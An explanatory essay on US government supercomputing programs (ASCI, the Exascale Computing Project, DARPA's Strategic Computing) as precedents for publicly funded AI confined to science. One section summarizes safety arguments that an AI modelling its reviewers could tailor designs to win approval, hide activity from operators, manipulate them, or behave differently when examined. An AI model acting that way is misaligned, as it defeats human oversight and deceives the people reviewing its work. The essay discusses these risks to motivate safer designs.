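# The Exascale Computing Project and earlier US supercomputing programs as precedents for state-built frontier computing

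## Public supercomputers and domain-restricted AI

The Accelerated Strategic Computing Initiative (ASCI) and the Exascale Computing Project (ECP) were US Department of Energy (DOE) programs that took computing well past what the market was building at the time. ASCI began in 1995 so that the government could simulate its nuclear weapons instead of testing them with nuclear explosions. ECP ran from 2016 to 2024 and prepared scientific and weapons software for machines that perform a billion billion arithmetic operations a second. The US government is the only buyer for trustworthy simulations of its aging warheads. Some of ECP's civilian work, such as that on wind farms and engines, was useful to existing industries, but its work on cosmology and the origin of the chemical elements had no commercial market.

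The state has thus twice built leading-edge computers for missions with no commercial customer, and it might be able to do the same for AI confined to science. Some AI safety researchers want powerful systems that work on physics, chemistry or engineering and learn nothing about people. Developers of such systems would give up most of the current AI market, so a public buyer is an obvious option.

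### What the machines compute

A simulation code is a program in which people have written down the equations for some physical process, and which solves those equations numerically. Take heat spreading along a metal bar. The programmer cuts the bar into short cells, gives each cell a starting temperature and moves time forward in small steps. At each step the new temperature of cell *i* is

T_i(new) = T_i + k × (T_(i−1) − 2T_i + T_(i+1)),

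where *k* depends on the metal, the length of a cell and the length of a time step. A cell warms up if its two neighbors are on average hotter than it is. The rule costs about five additions and multiplications per cell, and the computer repeats it for every cell at every step. A weapons code works in the same spirit, but in three dimensions and with many kinds of physics acting on one another at once.

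Those additions and multiplications are floating-point operations, or arithmetic on numbers that can have a fractional part. Computer speed is usually measured in floating-point operations per second, or FLOP/s. A teraFLOP/s is 10^12 of them, a petaFLOP/s 10^15 and an exaFLOP/s 10^18. The Exascale Computing Project's *Overview of the ECP* defines exascale computing as the capability to perform 10^18 operations per second. A job that needs 10^18 operations takes a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days, on a machine running at 1 teraFLOP/s, and one second on a machine running at 1 exaFLOP/s.

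No single processor comes close to these speeds, so the machines use parallel processing, in which many processors work on parts of the same problem at once. With the heated bar, one processor could take the first thousand cells and another the next thousand. Each can work mostly independently, but the calculation for the cells at the ends depends on a temperature held by the neighboring processor, so the two must exchange numbers after every step. This exchange accounts for much of the difficulty of programming the machines, and waiting for it takes up much of the running time.

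In the early 1990s, it was very uncertain whether parallel computing would work at scale. According to Sandia Lab News' *Sandia’s heritage in Advanced Simulation and Computing*, researchers at Sandia, one of the weapons laboratories, won a prize in 1987 for a simulation on an early parallel machine, but many of their colleagues still had little faith in the technology. *Delivering Insight* (Larzelere, 2009), a history of ASCI's first decade, reports that many people thought nobody could program such computers effectively, while others expected that with thousands of parts something would always be broken. El Capitan, the weapons program's current flagship, has more than 11 million processor cores.

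Supercomputers are usually compared using Linpack, a test that times how long a machine takes to solve a dense system of linear equations, in which nearly every unknown appears in every equation. The Top500 list ranks the world's computers by their Linpack speed twice a year. It started as an exercise for a small German conference in June 1993, according to TOP500's *El Capitan Retains #1 as JUPITER Becomes Europe’s First Exascale System*. Linpack measures the speed a machine sustains, which is lower than the theoretical peak that vendors often quote. LineShine, a Chinese machine in Shenzhen, sustains about 80 percent of its peak, based on figures in TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026).

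LineShine has led the TOP500 ranking since June 2026, at 2.198 exaFLOP/s, and the top ten did not change in the November list (TOP500, 2026). The next three are DOE machines: El Capitan at 1.809 exaFLOP/s, Frontier at 1.353 and Aurora at 1.012.

Linpack is an easy test, though, because solving dense equations lets a processor do a lot of arithmetic on each number it fetches from memory. The heated bar allows only a handful of operations per number, so the processor spends most of its time waiting for data. TOP500 (2026) reports that El Capitan reaches 17.41 petaFLOP/s on HPCG, a companion test that resembles the bar more closely. That is about 1 percent of its Linpack speed. A machine ranked as exascale can therefore run far below exascale speed on a real scientific problem, which is one reason ECP adopted other measures of success.

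FLOP/s figures can also mislead because they depend on the precision of the numbers used. Linpack uses double-precision (64-bit) numbers, while AI training mostly uses numbers of 16 bits or fewer, which a chip can process much faster. An exaFLOP/s in an announcement about an AI data center therefore usually takes less hardware to reach than an exaFLOP/s on the Top500.

### The laboratories and their patron

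DOE owns 17 national laboratories. Its Office of Science funds civilian research, and that office's laboratories include Oak Ridge in Tennessee, which houses Frontier, and Argonne in Illinois, which houses Aurora. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), a semi-autonomous agency within DOE, is responsible for nuclear weapons. NNSA dates from 2000. ASCI was started earlier by an office named Defense Programs, which was then directly part of DOE.

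Three laboratories do the scientific work for NNSA. Los Alamos in New Mexico and Lawrence Livermore in California are responsible for the nuclear components of the weapons. Sandia, also in New Mexico, is responsible for the non-nuclear components, including firing systems, radars and the parachutes that slow a falling bomb. Once a year the three directors tell the President whether the weapons are still safe and will perform as expected. Maintaining confidence in the weapons without explosive tests is called stockpile stewardship, and ASCI was its computing program. It continues today as Advanced Simulation and Computing (ASC).

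In 2016 the Office of Science and NNSA formed a partnership, the Exascale Computing Initiative, to get exascale machines into the laboratories. ECP was the part that developed applications and software and supported vendor research. According to the Exascale Computing Project, the partnership also covered preparing buildings and one-time engineering work by computer vendors, with the purchase of the machines as a separate line. ECP did not buy Frontier, Aurora or El Capitan, so its budget does not include their price.

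The government was a customer long before any of this. ENIAC, one of the first electronic computers, calculated the expected yield of early hydrogen bomb designs. During the Cold War, the weapons laboratories routinely acquired each new "world's most powerful computer," in Larzelere's phrase. The Cray-1 of 1976 was the first supercomputer to make full use of vector processing, which applies one operation to a whole row of numbers at once. It and its successors became standard equipment for scientific computing, in the laboratories and outside them.

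By the early 1990s the arrangement was failing. The federal government, the dominant buyer of supercomputers, was trying to reduce its deficit, while the personal computer offered manufacturers a far larger market. Some supercomputer companies went bankrupt, and others merged or left the business. The laboratories were shrinking too. McCoy, Clouse and Neely write in *Reflections on Notable Events in High Performance Computing at LLNL Since 1995* that Dave Nowak, the first ASCI executive at Livermore, showed the laboratory's managers a slide that put its computing capability slightly below Finland's. All three have in turn run Livermore's part of the program, and they tell the story as an example of good marketing as much as of decline.

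The main dates from then on are these.

| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 1992 | The United States conducts its last nuclear test in September. President George H. W. Bush declares a moratorium in October. |
| 1995 | ASCI begins. |
| 1996 | ASCI Red, which Intel and Sandia developed together, becomes the first computer to pass 1 teraFLOP/s. |
| 2005 | Purple, an IBM machine at Livermore, meets ASCI's goal of 100 teraFLOP/s. |
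| 2016 | ECP begins. |
| 2022 | Frontier becomes the first machine on the Top500 to pass 1 exaFLOP/s. |
| 2024 | El Capitan arrives at Livermore. ECP ends. |
| 2025 | The White House orders the Genesis Mission, a DOE-led program to apply AI to science. |

Between ASCI Red and Frontier, speed grew by a factor of a million in 26 years, doubling about every 16 months. The machines' usefulness did not always grow as quickly. Purple arrived on schedule and could run what McCoy and colleagues call an entry-level simulation of a whole weapon in three dimensions, but such simulations did not become detailed enough for routine design and assessment until about 15 years later.

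### What it would mean to confine an AI to science

All of these programs grew up around simulation codes, whereas most current AI consists of learned models. To build a learned model of the heated bar, an engineer could leave out the equation, collect records of many bars, and let a training procedure adjust the numbers inside a very flexible mathematical function until its predictions matched the records. If the result is accurate, the function contains something equivalent to the law of heat flow, but nobody wrote it and it may be hard to find. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is a learned model. Simulations can also supply the training data for learned models. *Monotropic Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which argues for highly specialized models, gives the example of a model for structural analysis that learns from validated physics simulations.

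A simulation code is much easier to confine to one domain than a learned model. A heat code computes only heat because its equations describe nothing else. What a learned model contains depends on its training data and on what training happens to extract from it. Training a language model on a broad sample of the internet gives it knowledge of both chemistry and salesmanship. ASCI's programmers didn't have to work to keep other subjects out of their weapons codes, but anyone who wants a learned model to contain only scientific knowledge has to limit it deliberately and then check the result.

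Domain-restricted AI is AI built to work only on subjects such as physics, chemistry or engineering, without learning to model people or itself. The restriction applies to what the system knows and can represent, so a general chatbot does not become domain-restricted when a laboratory lets its staff use it only for chemistry. A public program's scientific purpose is likewise compatible with restricted models but does not require them. This applies to the Genesis Mission, which the Department of Energy's *The Genesis Mission* (2025) describes as an effort to build "the world's most powerful scientific platform." The program's first-year cohort had 297 projects, according to the department's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026).

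The case for leaving people out of what an AI models comes largely from Kumar and Garrabrant (2019), in *Thoughts on Human Models*. They imagine an advanced AI that designs a transit system for a new city, and engineers who review the design before it is built. A design that looks good is better evidence of a good design if the AI knows about transit but nothing about the reviewers, because an AI with a good model of what they approve of may have fitted the design to their approval. Kumar and Garrabrant describe this as keeping the audit independent. A system with an accurate picture of human psychology can also hide activity from operators, or manipulate them, much more easily. They suggest that even an ordinary programming error, such as a misplaced minus sign that gives a system the wrong goal, does less harm if the goal concerned abstract puzzles than if it concerned human preferences.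 Engineers who keep rejecting and repairing a system may still end up selecting a version that fools them, but Kumar and Garrabrant expect that pressure to be weaker than the pressure from an AI that models its reviewers directly.

A year later, Hubinger (2020) described a concrete version, named "STEM AI", in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*. The model would train purely on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics. Its developers would also use transparency tools, which are methods for inspecting a model's internal workings, to make sure that it was not thinking about anything outside those subjects. These tools are needed because restricting the training problems does not guarantee that the model's thinking stays within them. Hubinger points out that a model which considers only scientific questions could still create other models that consider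 more. Excluding self-knowledge fits the same plan, because a system with no notion that it is an AI being examined has little basis for behaving differently during the examination.

In practice, it is hard to separate technical domains from knowledge about people. People ride on transit systems, so specifying a good one requires saying something about them, and Kumar and Garrabrant concede that even abstract puzzles carry traces of whoever set them. The breadth of the domain also matters. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) holds that risk generally rises with a system's autonomy, its generality and its intelligence within a domain. It describes AlphaFold, which scores high only on intelligence, as easy to control. But a system able to take on hard problems across all of science would be much more general than AlphaFold, and its safety would depend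 more on its lack of knowledge about people.

That missing knowledge also makes the finances difficult. Customer service, tutoring, marketing and office work all depend on understanding what a person wants or means. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* mentions factual questions, summaries and brainstorming as common uses of chat systems. A model that had never learned from ordinary human writing would be poor at most of these. Common uses don't necessarily bring in the most revenue, but most paid uses of AI probably also depend on understanding people. A company that trained a restricted model would forgo those sales and still have to pay for the training. Hubinger says the confinement could "massively limit" what an advanced AI is good for.

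The comparison with warheads is inexact because science has paying customers. Drug companies buy drug discovery, and Hubinger thinks that advances in protein folding or nanotechnology might be worth more than anything else advanced AI could produce. But a restricted model would have to compete for those customers with general models that can also do chemistry, and whose developers can spread training costs over all their other uses. This competition, more than a lack of buyers, could leave restricted AI dependent on public money.

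## How a government mission became a computing target and a budget

In September 1994 the Department of Energy invited computer makers to Santa Fe, New Mexico, to discuss machines far more powerful than any then on sale. Nine companies presented papers: Cambridge Parallel Processing, Convex, Cray Computer, Cray Research, IBM, Intel's supercomputer division, Meiko, nCUBE and Thinking Machines. According to Larzelere, four of the nine had declared bankruptcy or left the supercomputer business within a year.

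### Why the market could not supply the machines

Supercomputer makers had long designed their machines for the government, whose weapons laboratories and defense agencies wanted much more speed than commercial users did. These machines did not necessarily appeal to anyone else, so the makers had few other customers when federal budgets tightened.

The move to parallel processing made things worse for supercomputer makers in the short run. Customers who bought parallel machines also had to rewrite their software, and many were reluctant to pay for that. Companies that had adopted parallel designs early, such as Thinking Machines, Kendall Square and MasPar, were going bankrupt or selling themselves in the early 1990s. Cray Research, the laboratories' main supplier in the 1980s, was slow to adopt parallel designs, and Silicon Graphics bought it in February 1996. By March 1995 nearly all of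 the companies from Santa Fe were out of business, in financial trouble or earning most of their revenue from other products.

IBM had other products, but it had itself nearly collapsed in the early 1990s. *‘ASCI’ Turns 20; David Turek Offers IBM Retrospective* (Russell, 2015) reprints an account by David Turek, the executive who led IBM's work for ASCI. He calls the program "instrumental" in the company's rebound. But this is a vendor's view of a valued customer, and supercomputers were only a small part of IBM's business.

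Vic Reis, who ran the department's Defense Programs, warned the companies at Santa Fe that the country would be out of the supercomputing business unless somebody acted. The government therefore had two reasons to pay. It needed machines that nobody was building, and some suppliers had to stay in business long enough to build them.

### From a warhead to 100 teraFLOP/s

Looking after the existing weapons called for a machine at least ten thousand times faster than the computers used to design them, which managed between a few million and a few billion operations a second. *DOE Needs to Improve Oversight of the $5 Billion Strategic Computing Initiative* (1999), a report by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, explains why less computing power was enough before. Key components were highly symmetrical, so a one- or two-dimensional simulation represented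 the whole component fairly well. The codes could leave out some of the physics because a nuclear test would resolve any uncertainty. New weapons also replaced old ones before the old ones reached the end of their design lives.

None of these shortcuts worked for weapons that had to last indefinitely without tests, because aging damage need not be symmetrical and a replacement part made by a modern process may behave differently from the original. Doug Post, a physicist quoted in Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *A New Day Dawns in Supercomputing* (2000), said the early designers had no real need to be efficient "as long as Mother Nature got to vote."

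In 1994 two Livermore scientists, Randy Christensen and Charlie McMillan, estimated how much computing power would be enough. They started from the "boost" of the primary, the trigger of a thermonuclear weapon. Boosting means burning a small amount of fusion fuel inside the primary so that more of the fission fuel reacts. Simulating this in two dimensions with sufficient resolution took 500 hours on a Cray YMP, a vector supercomputer. The rest of the estimate, which Larzelere reprints, went as follows.

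| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Start with a two-dimensional run | | 500 Cray hours |
| Add the third dimension | × 1,000 | 500,000 Cray hours |
| Put in better physics | × about 100 | 50 million Cray hours |
| Finish the run in 100 hours | ÷ 100 hours | 500,000 Crays working at once |
| Convert Crays to speed | × 333 megaFLOP/s | about 167 teraFLOP/s |

Fifty million hours is about 5,700 years, so nobody could have run the calculation on a single Cray. The 500 hours and the 333 megaFLOP/s described existing codes and an existing machine, while the other numbers involved judgment.

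The factor of 1,000 for the third dimension depends on the resolution, which is classified. For example, a mesh with 1,000 cells on each side has a million cells in two dimensions and a billion in three. A coarser mesh would have given a smaller factor.

The factor of 100 for better physics was the least certain number. The existing codes relied on empirical factors, numbers that programmers had adjusted to match tests of particular weapons. As the weapons aged or engineers altered them, those adjustments would become unreliable, and the codes would have to calculate the underlying physics instead. In 1994 those new codes had not been written, so nobody could time them. If better physics had required 10 times as much computing, the result would have been 17 teraFLOP/s, and with a factor of 1,000 it would have been 1.7 petaFLOP/s.

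GAO, unlike Livermore, says that better physics could make the calculation another 100,000 times larger, on top of the factor of 1,000 for the third dimension. That would require 167 petaFLOP/s, a thousand times Livermore's result, although GAO reports the same goal of 100 teraFLOP/s. Livermore's two factors multiply to exactly 100,000, so GAO's auditors probably mistook the combined factor for the physics factor.

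Christensen and McMillan chose the 100-hour run because an analyst who waits about four days still remembers what the calculation was for and can repeat it often enough to solve a problem. This is sensible, but a laboratory willing to wait six weeks for each answer could have used a machine with a tenth of the speed.

The last step also implicitly assumes that a new machine would use as large a share of its peak speed as the Cray did, because the 333 megaFLOP/s figure was the Cray's peak. Parallel machines tend to use a smaller share because their processors often wait for data.

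Christensen and McMillan knew the number was provisional. They expected research to reveal more physics, which would raise the requirement, and to produce better algorithms, which would lower it. They hoped the two effects would cancel out. Los Alamos and Sandia later confirmed the calculation independently. ASCI's planners then allowed for gains from more efficient programming and set the goal at 100 teraFLOP/s.

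When a coarse simulation produces an odd result, its users can't tell whether it is real physics or an error from dividing space and time into pieces that are too large. Christensen and McMillan also predicted that at about 100 teraFLOP/s, numerical errors would be small enough for users to tell the difference. The 100-teraFLOP/s goal was therefore a minimum for useful work, and Mark Seager, who led Livermore's work on ASCI machines, called it the "entry level" for full-scale simulations of exploding weapons.

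Other officials gave different numbers. Steve Berggren, the Air Force officer who drafted ASCI's first strategic plan in 1994, asked for memory and processor speed to improve by factors of 1,000 or more. In 1996 Sandia's director, C. Paul Robinson, told Congress that hardware and software together had to become 100 to 1,000 times more capable. Siegfried Hecker of Los Alamos told Congress they had to become 10,000 times more powerful. Some of this spread may reflect the laboratories' different jobs, since Sandia handles the non-nuclear parts. Still, 100 teraFLOP/s is best read as an order-of-magnitude estimate. Its advantage was that it started from a required task, so critics could dispute each factor separately.

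### The ten-year deadline

Livermore's most powerful computer at the time provided 13.7 gigaFLOP/s. The increase it needed was

100 × 10^12 ÷ (13.7 × 10^9) ≈ 7,300.

The computer industry measured itself against Moore's law, best known as the rule that a chip's performance doubles about every 18 months at roughly constant cost. At that rate, performance grows about 100-fold in ten years (120 ÷ 18 ≈ 6.7 doublings, and 2^6.7 ≈ 100), so Livermore could expect about 1.4 teraFLOP/s for the same money by 2005. ASCI wanted about 70 times more than that. Its target was a 7,300-fold increase in ten years, which required performance to double roughly every nine months. At the industry's normal pace, that increase would have taken about 19 years.

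Measuring from Livermore's machine overstates the gap, because faster computers existed elsewhere. In early 1995 a Fujitsu computer at Japan's National Aerospace Laboratory ran Linpack at 170 gigaFLOP/s, and an Intel Paragon at Sandia reached 143. Starting from the Japanese machine, the increase is about 590-fold and would have taken about 14 years at the normal pace. By this rough estimate, ASCI paid to get its machine between four and nine years early. The estimate assumes that someone would have kept building the largest computers, which was doubtful in 1995.

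ASCI's leaders had two reasons to think that those years mattered. One was the age of the weapons, which were typically designed to last about 20 years. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory calculated that almost all of them would be at least that old by 2004. The weapons contain highly radioactive material, and scientists did not understand well how decades of radiation would affect the components around it.

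The other was the age of the scientists and engineers who had worked on past nuclear tests. The laboratories could check a new code against data from those tests, but they needed these people to make sense of the data, and most of them would have retired by about 2005. Larzelere points out that the retirements were fairly predictable, whereas nobody knew how quickly the weapons would change. The retirements were therefore a firmer basis for the deadline.

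Reis told the Santa Fe workshop that the program had a ten-year window. Without adequate simulation by then, he said, the country would need to go back to testing, and that "will probably not be an option." GAO gives the deadline as fiscal year 2004, and Larzelere gives it as 2005. Few other supercomputing missions have such a deadline, and ASCI was hard to postpone because each year of delay meant losing people who could not be replaced.

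### How Congress came to pay

ASCI entered the federal budget at a bad time for new spending. Republicans had won the House of Representatives in November 1994, largely on a promise to end deficits. President Clinton responded in February 1995 with a budget that would end 130 programs and cut $144 billion in total, but that included $45 million for ASCI in fiscal year 1996. The House voted to abolish the Department of Energy, along with the Departments of Commerce and Education, before a compromise with the Senate spared it.

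Congressional committees disagreed about the new program. The House National Security Committee added $40 million to the request, while the House appropriations committee added nothing. The Senate Armed Services Committee questioned whether science could replace testing. According to a June 1995 ASCI newsletter, which Larzelere reproduces, the committee thought the only near-term alternatives were underground tests and hydronuclear experiments, which release very little nuclear energy. After a brief government shutdown, Congress passed an omnibus budget that gave ASCI $85 million, equal to the request plus the National Security Committee's $40 million.

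For several years afterwards, Congress gave the program more than the President asked for. Its budget reached $747 million in 2001, nearly nine times the first appropriation. The requests also grew quickly. The fiscal year 2000 request was more than double the department's 1995 forecast. GAO attributed this partly to the shift from tests to simulation and partly to weak cost estimates.

Larzelere attributes the generous funding to the clear vision ASCI presented each year and to the three laboratories planning together instead of competing. Dave Nowak of Livermore likewise thought that their joint committees had given Congress "a single vision and voice." Larzelere helped lead ASCI in its early years and Livermore commissioned his history, so it is unsurprising that he attributes the program's success to causes within it.

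The politics of the test ban probably mattered at least as much. According to GAO, Congress passed a nine-month moratorium on testing in September 1992, and President Bush signed it into law in October. Members who supported the ban could vote for ASCI as a way to make the ban safe, while those who distrusted it could vote for ASCI as money for the weapons laboratories. In 1996 Floyd Spence, who chaired the House National Security Committee, issued a report that accused the Clinton administration of deliberately eroding the stockpile and quoted the laboratory directors on how far short the computers fell. Yet his committee had added $40 million to ASCI's budget the year before.

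### Saving the laboratories

In a 2005 interview with Larzelere, Reis described another motive. He recalled that Hazel O'Leary, then the energy secretary, had told him to shrink the weapons complex in an orderly way, and he knew that Clinton wanted a treaty banning nuclear tests. "The first thing I had to do was to save the Laboratories," he said, and the treaty gave him the reason to do it. He thought the laboratories were at their best on big experiments, and that without nuclear tests they would also need big computing.

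The laboratories were already interested in large-scale simulation before the moratorium. Frank Bobrowicz of Los Alamos argued in a 1991 paper that realistic "numerical experiments" could come to guide weapons work. In late 1992 Christensen proposed that Livermore create a Numerical Test Site, a name chosen to share its initials with the Nevada Test Site. He wanted it to improve weapons simulation, help industry with problems such as car design, and re-establish Livermore as a place for projects too big for universities or companies.

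One of the two people who produced the 100-teraFLOP/s estimate had already been campaigning for something like ASCI, and the laboratories that confirmed the estimate stood to receive money and machines. This is a reason to be careful with the factors that depended on judgment, which no outsider could easily check, though it doesn't make the arithmetic wrong.

There is also evidence that the laboratories were not simply lobbying. Bruce Tarter, Livermore's director at the time, remembered being "very skeptical" of ASCI, partly because the laboratory's earlier parallel computers had been disappointing. Many weapons scientists shared these doubts. The directors' testimony that existing computers were far too weak could either express doubt about the plan or support a request for funds. In the summer of 1996, the JASON group, a panel of mostly university scientists who advise the government, reviewed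 ASCI and concluded that the program was on a good path to the simulations it needed.

Saving the laboratories and maintaining the weapons were closely connected. When Clinton endorsed a complete test ban in August 1995, he cited assurances from the energy secretary and the laboratory directors that they could maintain the deterrent without testing. The directors probably would not have given such assurances while their laboratories were being run down. Reis's plan gave the laboratories a scientific challenge and a budget, which helped the President win the directors' support for the treaty.

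ASCI is a limited precedent because it had more than a real technical need behind it. Three large institutions depended on the program for their future, and the President could not do without their judgment. A program to build AI for science might have the technical need without any institution in that position.

### The case for exascale

The argument for the next generation of machines relied much more on international competition. In June 2002 Japan's Earth Simulator, which NEC had built for climate and geology research, took first place on the Top500 at 35.9 teraFLOP/s, about five times the speed of ASCI White, the Livermore machine it displaced. The US stockpile's needs had not changed, but a foreign civilian machine was now faster than any at the weapons laboratories. In 2004 Congress passed the Department of Energy High-End Computing Revitalization Act, which required the department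 to provide leading machines for open research.

IBM and Livermore were already developing Blue Gene/L, a computer made of a very large number of simple, low-power processors. In the account Russell reprints, Turek says it beat the Earth Simulator by more than a factor of 10 and helped the United States "recapture leadership." ASCI had paid for Blue Gene/L as a weapons machine, but Turek was now judging it by how it compared with a foreign rival.

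Exascale became a goal around 2008, when Roadrunner, at Los Alamos, became the first computer to pass 1 petaFLOP/s. According to the Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility, which runs Frontier, the years of workshops and reports that followed all shared the core idea that the United States needed exascale computers to stay competitive.

The scientific argument resembled Livermore's from 1994. Bronson Messer, the facility's director of science, recalled that petascale simulations had too few grid points to capture small-scale phenomena and had to leave out some of the physics in fields such as climate, nuclear engineering and the study of stars. Christensen and McMillan had turned the same two shortages, of resolution and of physics, into factors of 1,000 and 100. But Messer, speaking for many fields at once, concluded only that they needed "orders of magnitude" more capability.

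The exaFLOP/s target was the next thousandfold step after a petaFLOP/s, not an estimate of how much computing would be enough. Climate and reactor models need different amounts of computing, so no single calculation could give the right target for both. A round number was easy to explain and gave the various fields a goal they could agree on.

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) sponsored a study by Peter Kogge of the University of Notre Dame and other experts on whether an exascale computer was possible by 2015. In 2008 they concluded that it was unlikely without a change of direction, chiefly because of power consumption, which their best forecast put at more than three times the target.

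Organizing the effort took a long time because the mission had no single owner. An early Office of Science program called Nexus/Plexus never fully got started. Three laboratories formed an alliance in 2010, and three others formed a second soon after. The laboratories then replaced both with a seven-member group called E7. The arrangements that lasted came later, with research contracts for computer vendors and a joint purchasing effort in 2012, and ECP in 2016. By contrast, ASCI had gone from a strategic plan to its first appropriation in less than two years.

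In July 2015 President Obama signed an executive order creating the National Strategic Computing Initiative. Its first objective was an exascale system about 100 times as capable as the 10-petaFLOP/s machines of the day, across a range of applications that the government needed. This goal was better defined than a Linpack score because it referred to performance on real applications, but it still didn't come from a specific problem that somebody had to solve by a set date.

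Some of the urgency came from competition with China, whose Tianhe-2 had led the Top500 since June 2013. In April 2015 the US government stopped Intel from selling China the chips to upgrade it. A year later Sunway TaihuLight, a Chinese machine with processors designed in China, took first place at 93 petaFLOP/s. The Oak Ridge facility also mentions exascale efforts in Japan and the European Union. Having a rival helps win a budget, but it is a poor guide to how large a machine should be, because the target changes whenever the rival builds another one.

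Weapons remained part of the case for the project throughout. ECP's stated mission was to address "currently intractable problems of strategic importance and national interest." *Transitioning ASCR after ECP* (2020), a review by the department's Advanced Scientific Computing Advisory Committee (ASCAC), found that the exascale program's existence was "predicated on the longstanding collaboration" between the department's civilian and weapons computing offices. Exascale therefore shows that civilian science can share a large program with the weapons laboratories, but it is unknown whether science could have won the money alone.

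The Oak Ridge facility wrote in 2021 that the government had to pay because private companies were unlikely to have the budget or the business case to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a new generation of supercomputers. That was reasonable at the time, but AI companies have since spent far more on their own computers.

### DARPA's search for machine intelligence

The government had already tried to build advanced computing around AI. From 1983 to 1993, DARPA's Strategic Computing Initiative, which was separate from ASCI despite the similar name, spent an extra $1 billion on computer research aimed at machine intelligence. Roland and Shiman tell its history in *Strategic Computing* (2002). DARPA commissioned their work and later withdrew its funding, and they reached their own conclusions.

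Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's computing office, pictured the program as a pyramid. Shared facilities for making and testing chips were at the bottom, and above them were microelectronics, computer architecture and AI software. Advances would flow upwards until the top layer delivered machines that could see, hear, speak and think. The designers expected these machines to run ten billion instructions a second. DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, sold the plan by linking it to President Reagan's military buildup. Twenty years before the Earth Simulator, he also appealed to fears of competition from Japan, which had its own advanced computing program, the Fifth Generation.

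DARPA had no customer with a problem as specific as an untested warhead. Roland and Shiman say it had to invent uses for intelligent machines, much as the early electricity companies had to invent customers. It settled on demonstrations for each of the armed services. Issues in Science and Technology's *Computer technology*, a review of the book, lists an electronic assistant for Air Force pilots, battle management software for the Navy and robotic vehicles for the Army, all "intended to appeal" to their future users. The services could presumably carry on if these systems didn't work, but the weapons laboratories needed theirs to work because their directors had to report on the stockpile every year.

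The results were uneven. By the fall of 1989, a speech system called Sphinx could recognize a thousand-word vocabulary from any speaker with 94 percent accuracy, in close to real time. Computer vision made progress but had no breakthrough. Expert systems, which are programs that encode a specialist's knowledge as rules, worked when programmers built them for one job, but DARPA never got the general version it had wanted.

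The hardware did much better. DARPA's money helped Thinking Machines and Intel show that computers with very many processors could work, and speeds rose quickly. Stephen Squires, who managed this part of the program, tried for a while to get the new machines to run real applications. Roland and Shiman write that by 1991 he had given up on machine intelligence and was pursuing speed for its own sake, aiming for a trillion operations a second by 1996. DARPA moved on to a high performance computing program, whose "grand challenges" were difficult problems that suited the machines it already had.

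Roland and Shiman blame the failure mainly on the program's parts, which never connected as Kahn had planned, and they identify software as the main weakness. The lack of a binding requirement also helps explain the failure, but only in part. ASCI's codes solved equations that physicists largely knew, whereas nobody in the 1980s knew how to build an intelligent machine, and a demanding customer would not have changed that.

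However, a firm requirement might have made it harder for speed to replace the original goal. ASCI was also under pressure to build fast computers, but according to Larzelere, its leaders kept asking how each decision supported stockpile stewardship. They could do so because the 100 teraFLOP/s target came from a problem that would remain after the machine arrived.

Strategic Computing missed its main goal but helped ASCI a great deal. Intel's DARPA work produced a computer that the company sold as the Paragon. Sandia's Paragon was the second fastest computer in the world in early 1995, and the same Intel team went on to build ASCI Red. Reis, who was DARPA's director in 1990 and 1991, met Gil Weigand there. Weigand supervised several of the agency's supercomputing projects, and Reis later chose him as ASCI's first director.

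## How the government bought computers that did not yet exist

On January 5, 1995, Gil Weigand told the computing directors of the three weapons laboratories that ASCI's first machine would exceed 1 teraFLOP/s and would go to Sandia. Nobody yet sold a computer that fast, and ASCI would not receive its first appropriation to buy one until November.

The laboratories had to choose a company based on its design, years before the machine could run. Over time they developed a fairly regular procedure for this. They agree on a few firm requirements and a longer list of targets. Companies send in proposals, and the winner is paid for engineering as well as hardware. It first delivers a small early system, so that programmers can start adapting their codes, and then the full machine. The laboratory accepts the machine once it has passed agreed tests. ASCI Red went through only some of these steps,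 and ASCI added others as it bought its next machines.

### ASCI Red

The directors from Los Alamos and Livermore had expected to get the first machine, since their laboratories had relied most on nuclear tests. Weigand sided with Ed Barsis of Sandia, who wanted a massively parallel computer, in which a fast network would join thousands of ordinary microprocessors, each with its own memory. Barsis proposed to pass 1 teraFLOP/s on Linpack before the end of 1996. That was nearly six times the speed of the fastest computer then running, and many computer scientists did not expect anyone to reach that speed before 2000.

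To get started, Defense Programs took $15 million from its technology-transfer budget, which paid for laboratory research that could help American companies compete. The rules required such spending to benefit both industry and the weapons program, and ASCI's staff persuaded the financial managers that Red would. Sandia issued a request for proposals on April 4, 1995, and gave companies 30 days to answer. By June, evaluators from all three laboratories and headquarters had chosen Intel.

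Intel's design used 9,216 Pentium Pro processors, then the company's most powerful desktop chip, in 85 cabinets the size of large refrigerators. The network connecting them was new. The processors that did the calculating ran a small operating system, based on software from Sandia, that used little memory and seldom interrupted their work. A fault in any one processor, disk or power supply could stop the whole computer. One columnist imagined Red ending up in a museum without having fulfilled its promises.

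Intel ran the Linpack benchmark on the first 11 cabinets of ASCI Red in October 1996 and measured 208 gigaFLOP/s. The machine passed 1 teraFLOP/s at Intel's plant on December 4. By June 1997 it was working at Sandia and had reached 1.338 teraFLOP/s.

According to Barsis, the contract obliged Intel to keep delivering hardware until the machine met its specifications. This guarantee was sensible for a parallel computer, because adding processors usually adds speed, but it would have been much less useful if the network had been unreliable or nobody had managed to program the machine. Barsis's team also asked for a larger network than the first processors needed, so Sandia could install faster processors in 1999. The upgrade raised the peak speed to 3.15 teraFLOP/s, and Red stayed in service until 2005.

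Intel left the supercomputer business within a year of delivering Red. Its complete machines competed with those of the companies that bought its processors. ASCI had received its first computer on time but lost the supplier, and it needed several more machines to reach 100 teraFLOP/s.

### ASCI Blue

After the January meeting, Weigand told Los Alamos and Livermore to work out the next purchase together. In March 1995 the laboratories compared designs on a whiteboard. Barsis drew Sandia's design in red, and Bill McCurdy of Livermore drew the alternative in blue, which is how the machines got their names. In the Blue design, several processors shared one memory, and a network linked many such groups.

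John Morrison of Los Alamos recalled that his side thought Sandia's architecture was effective but did not expect the market to support it. Shared-memory computers had better commercial prospects. A company could develop the basic unit for its other customers and sell many of these units to ASCI, so it would have less reason to leave the business afterwards.

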